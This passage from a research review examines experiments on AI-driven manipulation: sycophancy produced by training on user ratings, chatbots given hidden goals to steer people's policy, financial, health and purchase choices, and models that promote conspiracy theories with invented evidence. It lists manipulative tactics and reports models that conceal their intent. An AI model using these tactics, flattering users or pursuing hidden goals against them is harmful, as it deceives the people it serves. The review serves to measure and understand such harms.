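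*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a related form of training with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Two models each wrote pairs of messages, 20 simulated people voted on each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

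The paper's summary reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches. El and Zou showed real people product descriptions that the model wrote before and after training, and people preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Training made the descriptions somewhat more appealing, but false claims were too rare to explain most of the preference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the replies with the highest reward. If 20% of a model's replies flatter the user but 40% of its highest-scoring replies do, training on those scores will make flattery more common. A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling the model's replies and estimating both percentages.

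Data from real users suggest that their ratings could reward some kinds of manipulation but not others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Conversations in which users' beliefs had actually become distorted also got more positive ratings. But ratings were well below average where users had acted or made value judgements in a distorted way. People may be quicker to notice a bad decision than a false belief. If so, training on ratings would discourage manipulation that leads to bad decisions but encourage manipulation that leads to false beliefs.

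One well-documented case comes from a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and it believes this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update included several other changes, so the case does not show how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI did not report any effect on users' behaviour.

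User profiles can also make models agree inappropriately, even without retraining. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that giving 14 models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In a separate training experiment on a small model, changing which values the scoring instructions emphasised made a difference of about 3 points. An audit that leaves out users' profiles could therefore underestimate a model's tendency to please them.

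### Why the effects may still be small

A manipulative message has no effect on someone who never notices it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that a message changes a person's opinion only if she receives it, meaning that she notices and understands it, and then accepts it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Prior attitudes affect the second probability and attention affects both. People who follow politics closely receive many messages, but they know enough to recognise and reject those that conflict with their views. If they receive 80% of messages and accept 5% of those, 4% of messages persuade them. People who pay little attention might receive 10% and accept 30%, which gives 3%. People in between might receive 50% and accept 20%, which gives 10%, so they could be the easiest to influence. In an experiment that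 makes everyone read the message, the first probability is nearly 1, so the least attentive group would be the easiest to persuade.

Competing messages also reduce the effect. Zaller argued that people usually answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind. If someone can think of two reasons for a policy and two against, one new reason in favour raises the supportive share from 50% to 60%. With twenty on each side, it raises the share to only 51%. The model therefore predicts larger effects on unfamiliar topics, and smaller ones when people hear from the other side before they answer. Most persuasion experiments present one side and ask for an opinion immediately afterwards, when the new reason is easiest to remember.

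People may also learn to distrust a source that manipulates them. Suppose an honest shopping chatbot persuades 20% of customers on each visit, while one that exaggerates persuades 30% on the first visit. Half of the second chatbot's customers discover the exaggeration and ignore that chatbot from then on, so it persuades 15% on each later visit. After three visits the two chatbots have made the same number of sales, and after four the honest one is ahead. A single-session experiment would record only the dishonest chatbot's early advantage. Training for long-term engagement would discourage this kind of manipulation, but it could still reward manipulation that customers never discover.

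Chatbots and older methods may also differ in how likely people are to receive a message and to accept it. A chatbot holds a person's attention and can answer her objections, so she may be more likely to accept its message than an advertisement's, but she receives it only if she starts the conversation and raises the subject. Velez and colleagues use the receive-and-accept model to explain why a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use had little effect.

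Low reception can therefore cancel any advantage a chatbot gains from having more messages to choose from. Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's hundredfold advantage over a video ad disappeared once they counted the people who declined to talk.

Researchers could measure reception and acceptance in one experiment by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a written message, and to a version they must complete or one they can ignore. They should compare intention-to-treat effects, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than those who do not.

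## Running an experiment with people

Simulated users can show which tactics a training method rewards, but measuring how far those tactics change what people do requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues designed a procedure for measuring this and used it to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has released the materials needed to repeat the work.

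### From the first rating to the debriefing

Each experiment has six steps:

1. **First rating.** Participants give their starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rate their support for a proposal. In finance they divide an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a riskier one, and in health they rate their preference between two food supplements.
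2. **Random assignment.** About a third of participants go into each of three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model has a hidden goal, such as moving money into the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it has a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions forbid it to invent information or deceive. The control group reads static cards.
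3. **Chat or cards.** Participants in the two steering conditions exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group turns over six short cards that, taken together, favour one side.
4. **Second rating.** Everyone answers the original question again.
5. **Action.** Participants decide whether to commit themselves in principle and whether to commit money.
6. **Debriefing.** A video and a written explanation reveal what was really going on, and a compulsory quiz checks that participants understood.

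The tasks in step 5 depended on the domain. Policy participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaigning charity. Finance participants could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra $1, which might double or halve, on the strategy they had chosen. Health participants could ask to see a health adviser and trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements. They prevented participants from leaving the browser window during the policy task so that nobody could look up the charities.

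### From ratings to odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues convert each pair of ratings into a yes or no. Suppose the model or the cards argue for the high end of the scale, and a participant moves from a starting rating s to a final rating f:

- If s is below 50, her belief has flipped if f is above 50.
- If s is 50 or more, her belief has strengthened if she has covered at least half the remaining distance, so that f ≥ s + (100 − s) ÷ 2.

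Someone who starts at 60 therefore has to reach 80 to count as strengthened. When the argument is for the low end, the rules are reversed. Each person counts towards only one of the two measures. Her starting rating and the direction of the argument determine which one, so the chat cannot affect how the researchers classify her.

The thresholds make the results easy to count but discard a lot of information. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while a move from 10 to 49 does not. Also reporting the average change in points would show whether the flips came from large shifts or from people who were nearly undecided.

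In finance, 327 of the 502 people who started on the other side flipped under explicit steering (65%), compared with 153 of 435 who read cards (35%). That is a difference of 30 percentage points, and people under explicit steering were 1.85 times as likely to flip. The odds of flipping were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87 and 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54, so the odds ratio is 3.44. It would be wrong to read this as "more than three times as likely to flip".

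The table gives the rates calculated from the published counts, along with the published odds ratios. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39* | 1.46* |
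| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83* | 2.10* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25* | 1.34* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53* | 4.76* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05* | 3.44* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38* | 1.52* |
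| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73* | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible participants in health and 49% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless summarise the model as most effective in finance and least effective in health, which matches the ranking by odds ratio. The odds ratio is far higher in finance because the finance cards worked so badly, strengthening 17% of beliefs compared with 58% for the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that presentation may explain this gap, since the health cards were framed as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. The chatbot may also have been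 worse at discussing health, where participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because of its built-in safety rules.

The effects on action are smaller than most of the effects on belief, and the petition result is ambiguous. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the side that the model or cards had argued for. The signing rate could rise because more people changed sides, even if nobody became more willing to sign. Asking for a financial adviser is also ambiguous, since it could reflect either commitment to the new strategy or doubts about it.

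Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make a commitment or give money. However, these tests pooled all three conditions, so people in India may be more willing to sign and donate whether or not they have talked to a chatbot.

### Why counting tactics is not enough

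To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

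At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so by this count the explicitly steered model was more than three times as manipulative. However, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. The petition-signing rates were 40.3% and 38.8%, and the published counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The extra cues did not triple the number of signatures, though they may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

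Some cues may also backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting. Instructions to manipulate did matter in health, where explicit steering flipped 55% of beliefs and non-explicit steering 41%. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused that gap.

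The counts are uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of borderline replies it agreed with human readers only 57% of the time. Tests that use different judges or definitions of guilt-tripping could give quite different rates for the same model.

These results limit what benchmarks without human participants can establish. *DarkBench* (2025) sends 660 prompts to each of 14 models, and another model checks the replies for six categories of manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. The test is cheap and repeatable, and a developer can run it before anyone uses the model. It also fits the view that a manipulative attempt is a process harm even if it fails. But the score measures how often a model produces the listed patterns, not how many people would act differently because of them.

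Simulated users are not an adequate substitute for real participants. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the cue rates rose to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than double the rates with real people. They attribute the rise mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

Other studies have compared simulated opinion change with opinion change in real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched simulated people from six models one-to-one with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found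 that models give too little weight to emotional appeals, so tests on simulated users could underestimate tactics based on fear or guilt. The choice of simulated user can also change which model appears most persuasive, according to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026).

Automated analysis of real conversations does somewhat better, at least when it predicts changes in belief rather than detecting manipulation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to conversations between a chatbot and 1,035 people, and found that none correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. They then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The typical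 error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the actual changes (22 points). Predictions like these might help researchers choose which conversations to inspect, but they cannot replace asking the participants.

### Hidden goals and harmful goals

The DeepMind experiments varied how the model pursued its goal, while other researchers have varied the goal itself. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants imaginary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that nobody could verify or a cheap one with an expensive subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

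One version of the chatbot tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden incentive. It earned 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the emotional decisions, 42.3% of choices shifted towards a harmful option when the chatbot had the hidden incentive, 41.5% when it had both the incentive and the strategies, and 12.8% when it was the helpful chatbot. The financial figures are less certain because they differ between the results section (61.4% with the hidden incentive and 28.3% with the helpful chatbot) and the abstract (62.3% and 35.8%). The gap is either 33 or 27 percentage points, depending on which figures are right.

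Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective can be enough to sway people without sophisticated tactics, which resembles the DeepMind result for policy. But the chatbot without the list of tactics was also instructed to consider vulnerabilities associated with the participant's personality before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore shows that the list added little to a chatbot already set up to manipulate people.

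Shen and colleagues used their PUPPET framework to test whether harmful and prosocial hidden goals have different effects. Participants chose an everyday question, such as one about money, work or relationships, and rated a related statement. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. A harmful hidden goal might be to steer the user towards sponsored products, and the matching prosocial goal to point out cheaper alternatives. In two further conditions, the model had no hidden goal. The researchers also varied whether the model had the participant's profile, but this made no significant difference.

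When the model had a harmful goal, it moved participants' beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction. When it had a prosocial goal, it moved them by −2.8 points without a profile and −0.4 with one, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. Shen and colleagues point to a ceiling effect to explain the difference. If participants already agree with a prosocial statement at 85 out of 100, the model can raise their rating by at most 15 points, and random changes in their answers are more likely to lower it. The harmful statements left more room for movement, so the results don't necessarily show that AI is better at manipulating people for bad ends than for good ones.

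A fairer test would try to both strengthen and weaken the same belief, starting near the middle of the scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100 were eligible. They were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. When standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, belief rose by 11.9 points in the first group and fell by 12.9 in the second, so arguing for the conspiracy theory was no more effective than arguing against it.

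### Isolating deception

Costello and colleagues also came closest to measuring how much of the effect depended on lying. In their third study, they no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to an automated fact-checker. The model now increased belief by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than in the earlier studies. It still reduced belief about as well as before, by 11.0 points.

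It would be a mistake to attribute the whole drop to the missing lies. In 14.8% of the conversations, the truthful model failed to argue for the conspiracy, often ending up arguing against it, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If x is the average effect in the remaining conversations, then

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6

which gives x ≈ 7.9. On this rough calculation, taking away the false claims cost the model about 4 of its original 11.9 points, and its failure to follow the instruction cost it another 3. The researchers' own comparison of conversations in which the model did argue for the theory gives a similar answer, with the truthful version keeping 64% of the standard version's effect.

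Even that estimate is uncertain, because the truthful and standard versions were tested in separate studies and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Participants in the truthful study were also about eleven years younger on average. Arguing against conspiracies had a similar effect in both studies, which suggests that the two samples were about equally easy to persuade, but randomly assigning people to the two versions within one study would have removed this uncertainty.

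The remaining 8 points may also be manipulation, because the model could still select suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them. A truthfulness rule removes false statements but allows misleading ones, so the difference it makes probably underestimates the full effect of deception.

In the fourth study, three newer models raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against them. An experiment on a model with safety training therefore measures whether the model follows the instruction to persuade, as well as how persuasive it can be. Researchers should report how often the model attempted the task. They should also include the conversations in which it made no attempt when they calculate the main result.

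### Why attitudes cannot stand in for action

Most of these outcomes are ratings, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked to a leading AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, for example on electoral reform or child poverty. The control group talked to an AI model about something unrelated, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

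The conversations increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. AI can therefore change people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

Measuring only attitudes would have been a poor guide to which approach produced the most action. In the first experiment, instructing the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were similar, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, information was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose from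 all the others, got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

One likely reason is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect, in which a supporter who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 cannot become more favourable, but a conversation can still get her to sign it. They concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

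Their headline evidence, the low correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, is weaker than it sounds. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The reversal for information, which appeared in the second experiment as predicted, is the better reason not to infer effects on actions from effects on attitudes.

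Costello and colleagues found another mismatch when they asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a conspiracy, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for it, the effects were much smaller and none was a statistically significant increase, even with models that had raised private belief by 16 points or more. People may be more careful about supporting a conspiracy publicly than about suspecting privately that it is true.

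Attitudes and actions do not always diverge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI model with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found that the AI had a larger effect on both. The share of people who made a real donation was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. But researchers have to measure actions to know whether they match attitudes, particularly when comparing methods of persuasion.

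### What the control group receives

An effect is always a difference from something, and these studies chose very different things:

| Study | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided static cards | What a conversation adds to a one-sided text |
| Sabour and colleagues | A chatbot that tries to help | Harm from bad advice, plus the loss of good advice |
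| Shen and colleagues | A chatbot with no hidden goal | What the hidden goal adds to ordinary advice |
| Costello and colleagues | The same chatbot arguing the other side | The total swing between the two directions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A chat about something unrelated | The whole effect of the persuasive conversation |

The second row affects how to interpret the largest figures in this field. In the financial decisions, Sabour and colleagues' helpful chatbot led people to switch to the good option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the chatbot with the hidden incentive. Part of the gap in harmful choices may therefore come from mistakes that the helpful chatbot prevented. A third group that received no advice would have separated this effect from that of the chatbot with the hidden incentive.

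Costello and colleagues had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, so their separate figures for each direction measure the change from before the conversation to after it. They justify this by noting that earlier studies with the same method found almost no change in such a group. Omitting the group is reasonable for a conspiracy theory, but it would be riskier for an opinion that people had never considered before the first question.

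An experiment comparing a chatbot with an older method needs at least three groups: people who use the chatbot, people exposed to the older method, and people who receive neither. Without the third group, a high odds ratio may mean either that the chatbot had a strong effect or that the older method had a weak one.

### Guessing the aim, low stakes and dropout

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Akbulut and colleagues tried to prevent this with cover stories, telling finance and health participants that they were testing a new AI platform. Such stories do not always work. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 28.9% of the people who made financial decisions with the strategy-equipped chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

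Some evidence suggests that results change little when participants guess the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, with a sample of more than 12,000, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not alter the effects. Costello and colleagues also argue that a wish to please would have raised sharing as well as belief, and it did not. The concern is greater when a chatbot has just spent several minutes urging someone to do what the next screen asks. Requiring a real name and email address, as the petition study did, gives participants more reason not to sign just to be polite.

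Low stakes are harder to fix. Finance participants in the DeepMind study could lose at most half of a $1 bonus, and the decisions in Sabour and colleagues' study were imaginary. People might be easier to influence when little is at stake, or they might pay less attention and absorb less of the argument, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Researchers could vary the stakes at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with bonuses from £0.50 to £4, and check whether the effect changes.

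Dropout can create an effect where none exists. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups of 1,000 would sign a petition whatever happened. If 100 of the non-signers in the chatbot group get annoyed and leave, 300 of the remaining 900 sign. That is 33.3%, so the chatbot appears to have raised signing by 3.3 points. The risk is greater in long or live studies. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants completed an average of 2.7 of their five planned conversations, partly because of pairing problems. The researchers dropped 47 of 413 trials as unfinished and another 182 because the participant's initial choice did not fit the design.

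A worst-case calculation shows how much dropout could change a result. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 4.0% of participants after assignment in their first experiment. The calculation assumes that both groups lost that share, that everyone missing from the persuasion group would have refused to sign, and that everyone missing from the control group would have signed. The effect would then fall from 12.8 points to 0.96 × 12.8 − 4.0 = 8.3 points. That is still a positive effect, but with 15% dropout the same calculation would give a negative one.

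### Ethical limits

Researchers must avoid causing serious harm, which limits the topics and participants they can study as well as the outcomes. Shen and colleagues left out scenarios involving self-harm or illegal acts, and acknowledge that their study may understate the danger in more serious situations. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions. This protected people who might have been distressed, but it also removed some of the people a manipulative system would be most likely to hurt, and an average effect among healthy adults may not apply to them. King reports that DeepMind is still exploring how to study higher-stakes subjects ethically, including deeply held personal beliefs.

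Debriefing is the main safeguard when a study has deceived its participants, and Costello and colleagues tested whether theirs worked. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy, a second one with access to the transcript corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction protected the participants, but once researchers have undone a manipulation, they can no longer observe how long it would have lasted.

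## Comparing AI and older methods on the same outcome

An experiment that tests only a chatbot can measure how much it influences people, but not whether an advertisement, a search ranking or a human adviser would have influenced them as much. Researchers have to test both methods in the same study to make that comparison. The few who have done so report results ranging from no advantage for the chatbot to a very large one, and much depends on how strong the alternative was.

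### What the two methods need to share

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a chatbot sells a novel better than an advertisement does. People who volunteer to discuss books with a chatbot are probably keener readers than people who happen to see an ad, so the publisher needs to randomly assign people from a single pool to one or the other. The publisher also needs to measure the same outcome after the same delay in both groups, since an opinion given straight after a message may fade within a month.

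Both systems should also have the same goal. If the chatbot is instructed to sell the novel and the search page only lists it first, the experiment compares a sales pitch with a high ranking.

Effort is the hardest thing to equalise, because it includes both the time people spend with each message and the work that goes into preparing it. A six-minute conversation has an advantage over a 30-second video, but the video has one if it is the best of forty and the chatbot is using its first set of instructions. Researchers may accept unequal effort if companies would use the methods that way, but the result then reflects differences in time and preparation as well as the effect of conversation.

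Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports a trial in which chatbots made hesitant parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, but no more so than standard written materials did. Parents spent at least three minutes with either one, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher. Without the written materials for comparison, the trial would have seemed to show that AI was especially persuasive. However, the three-minute minimum probably gave those materials more attention than they usually get, and the trial measured what parents said they would do rather than whether they vaccinated their children.

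### A search page against a sales assistant

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book when they chose it, but the researchers later paid them its price instead because of logistical problems.

One group used a search page that showed ten results at a time, with two randomly sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to one of five leading language models, which retrieved five books at a time and displayed the one sponsored book first. The share of sponsored books was therefore the same everywhere. The researchers gave the chatbot four different sets of instructions:

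| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
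| Persuading chatbot, concealing its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised sponsored choices by 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Telling the same models to persuade, with the interface unchanged, added another 34.4 points, nearly nine tenths of the total gap between the search page and the persuading chatbot.

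The ratio of 17 between the two gains over chance depends on the choices of about ten people. With the persuading chatbot, 247 of 404 people chose a sponsored book, about 166 more than expected by chance. With the search page, 90 of 402 did, only about 10 more than expected by chance. If ten of those 90 had chosen an unsponsored book instead, calculating the ratio would have meant dividing by roughly zero.

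The 95% confidence interval for the search page's rate runs from 18.3% to 26.5%. At 26.5%, the search page's gain would be 6.5 points and the ratio would fall from 17 to about 6. At 20.5%, the ratio would be 82, and below 20% it would be negative. The difference of 38.8 percentage points has an interval from 30.1 to 47.5, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 38.8-point gap is not a comparison with targeted advertising, because the search page had no persuasive text and no profile of the reader. The chatbot could also describe the competing books, which few advertisers can do. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to label the tactics in every description. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones, and linked them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It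 was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to unsponsored books and 42 points more likely to describe them in flat, minimal terms. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points.

Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot cast more doubt on the unsponsored ones, while extra praise had no clear association with sponsored choices. These are correlations, since the models adapted their tactics to each reader. But they suggest that some of the chatbot's advantage came from controlling how every book in the shop was described. A search page with rewritten descriptions might have part of the same effect, and adding one to the experiment would show how much of the effect depends on conversation.

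### Labels, detection and regret

A warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points. This reduction was not statistically significant, but the corrected interval extends to a 15-point reduction, so the true effect may be larger. Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent reduced the share by 20.5 points, partly because the chatbot toned down its tactics, but the share was still 18.3 points higher than with the search page. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed conditions about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two rounds are reliable only if both recruited similar readers.

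To find out whether people noticed the steering, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the average share of the named products that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but 80% of the products they named were sponsored. Among the few who reported bias on the search page, the figure was 24%, close to what guessing would produce.

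The low detection score in the labelled condition is harder to interpret. About 60% of participants in that condition reported no bias, although they had read a warning and seen the labels. Some may not have considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased.

After revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers let everyone reconsider whether to keep the book or take the dollar. Most people stood by their choice, but more changed their minds after using the persuading chatbot than after using the search page. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after using the chatbot, 26 now took the money, about one in six. On the search page, 10 of 133 did, about one in thirteen. A few people in each group switched from the money to the book. The drop in the number keeping their book was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along. The debriefing presented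 the study as one about AI manipulation, so its wording may have led some people to give up their book.

In another shopping experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products spent on average over €1 more (about 7% of the budget) than people who used ordinary search, but the products they bought had no better ratings. Users of the standard ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than the search group, so a chatbot may change what people buy even without instructions to sell. The participants were split across four groups, so these estimates are much less certain than those from the book experiment.

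### A chatbot against paid human advisers

A reader who chooses a sponsored novel has not necessarily made a mistake. In a financial experiment at the University of Bayreuth, one of the two options was always worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods. Participants first decided how much to invest in an index fund each time, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing x units per period, the payouts are proportional to:

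Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

At x = 50, these come to 43.68 for A and 42.68 for B, so A pays more whatever happens to the index. At x = 100, they come to 89.18 and 91.18, so B pays more. B becomes the better provider above about 67 units. The better choice does not depend on luck or on a person's attitude to risk, so the researchers could tell who had made a mistake.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others exchanged messages with a GPT-5 mini chatbot, another participant acting as an adviser, or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. Each adviser promoted a randomly assigned provider. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider. In one version, the chatbot appeared to belong to the investor's bank, and another participant playing the bank received the £2.50.

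| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Steering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 pp |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 pp |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 pp |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 pp |

The steering gap measures how much investors' choice of provider depended on which one the adviser promoted. By this measure, the bank's chatbot was 1.75 times as influential as the lay advisers and 1.25 times as influential as the professionals. The evidence for the comparison with professionals is much weaker, because only 200 investors spoke to one. Professionals did not differ reliably from the two chatbots combined when promoting the worse provider, the case most relevant to manipulation.

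Greubel and colleagues matched goals and effort fairly well. Investors could send up to ten messages to either kind of adviser. Most sent only one, and the number did not differ reliably between human and AI advisers. The researchers gave the chatbot no particular persuasion tactics, but it wrote longer replies and may also have understood the fees better. In a separate check, the same model identified the better provider 99% of the time, while more than a third of unadvised investors chose the wrong one. So part of its advantage over lay advisers may have come from being better at the task.

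Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not detectably weaken the influence of the bank's chatbot, although the investors did not know which provider earned the bank a bonus. Being good at the task protected people only partly. Among those who had invested enough for provider B to be the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, compared with 47.9% when the bank's chatbot promoted provider A.

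The design has two weaknesses. The researchers ran the conditions on different days, so investors were not randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person. Adjusting for differences such as age and financial literacy barely changed the results, but unmeasured differences could remain. Investors also had very little at stake. At the index's average rate of growth, choosing the worse provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence, while the adviser stood to gain £2.50. People choosing a real pension would have much more reason to check the advice.

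### Borrowing a benchmark from another study

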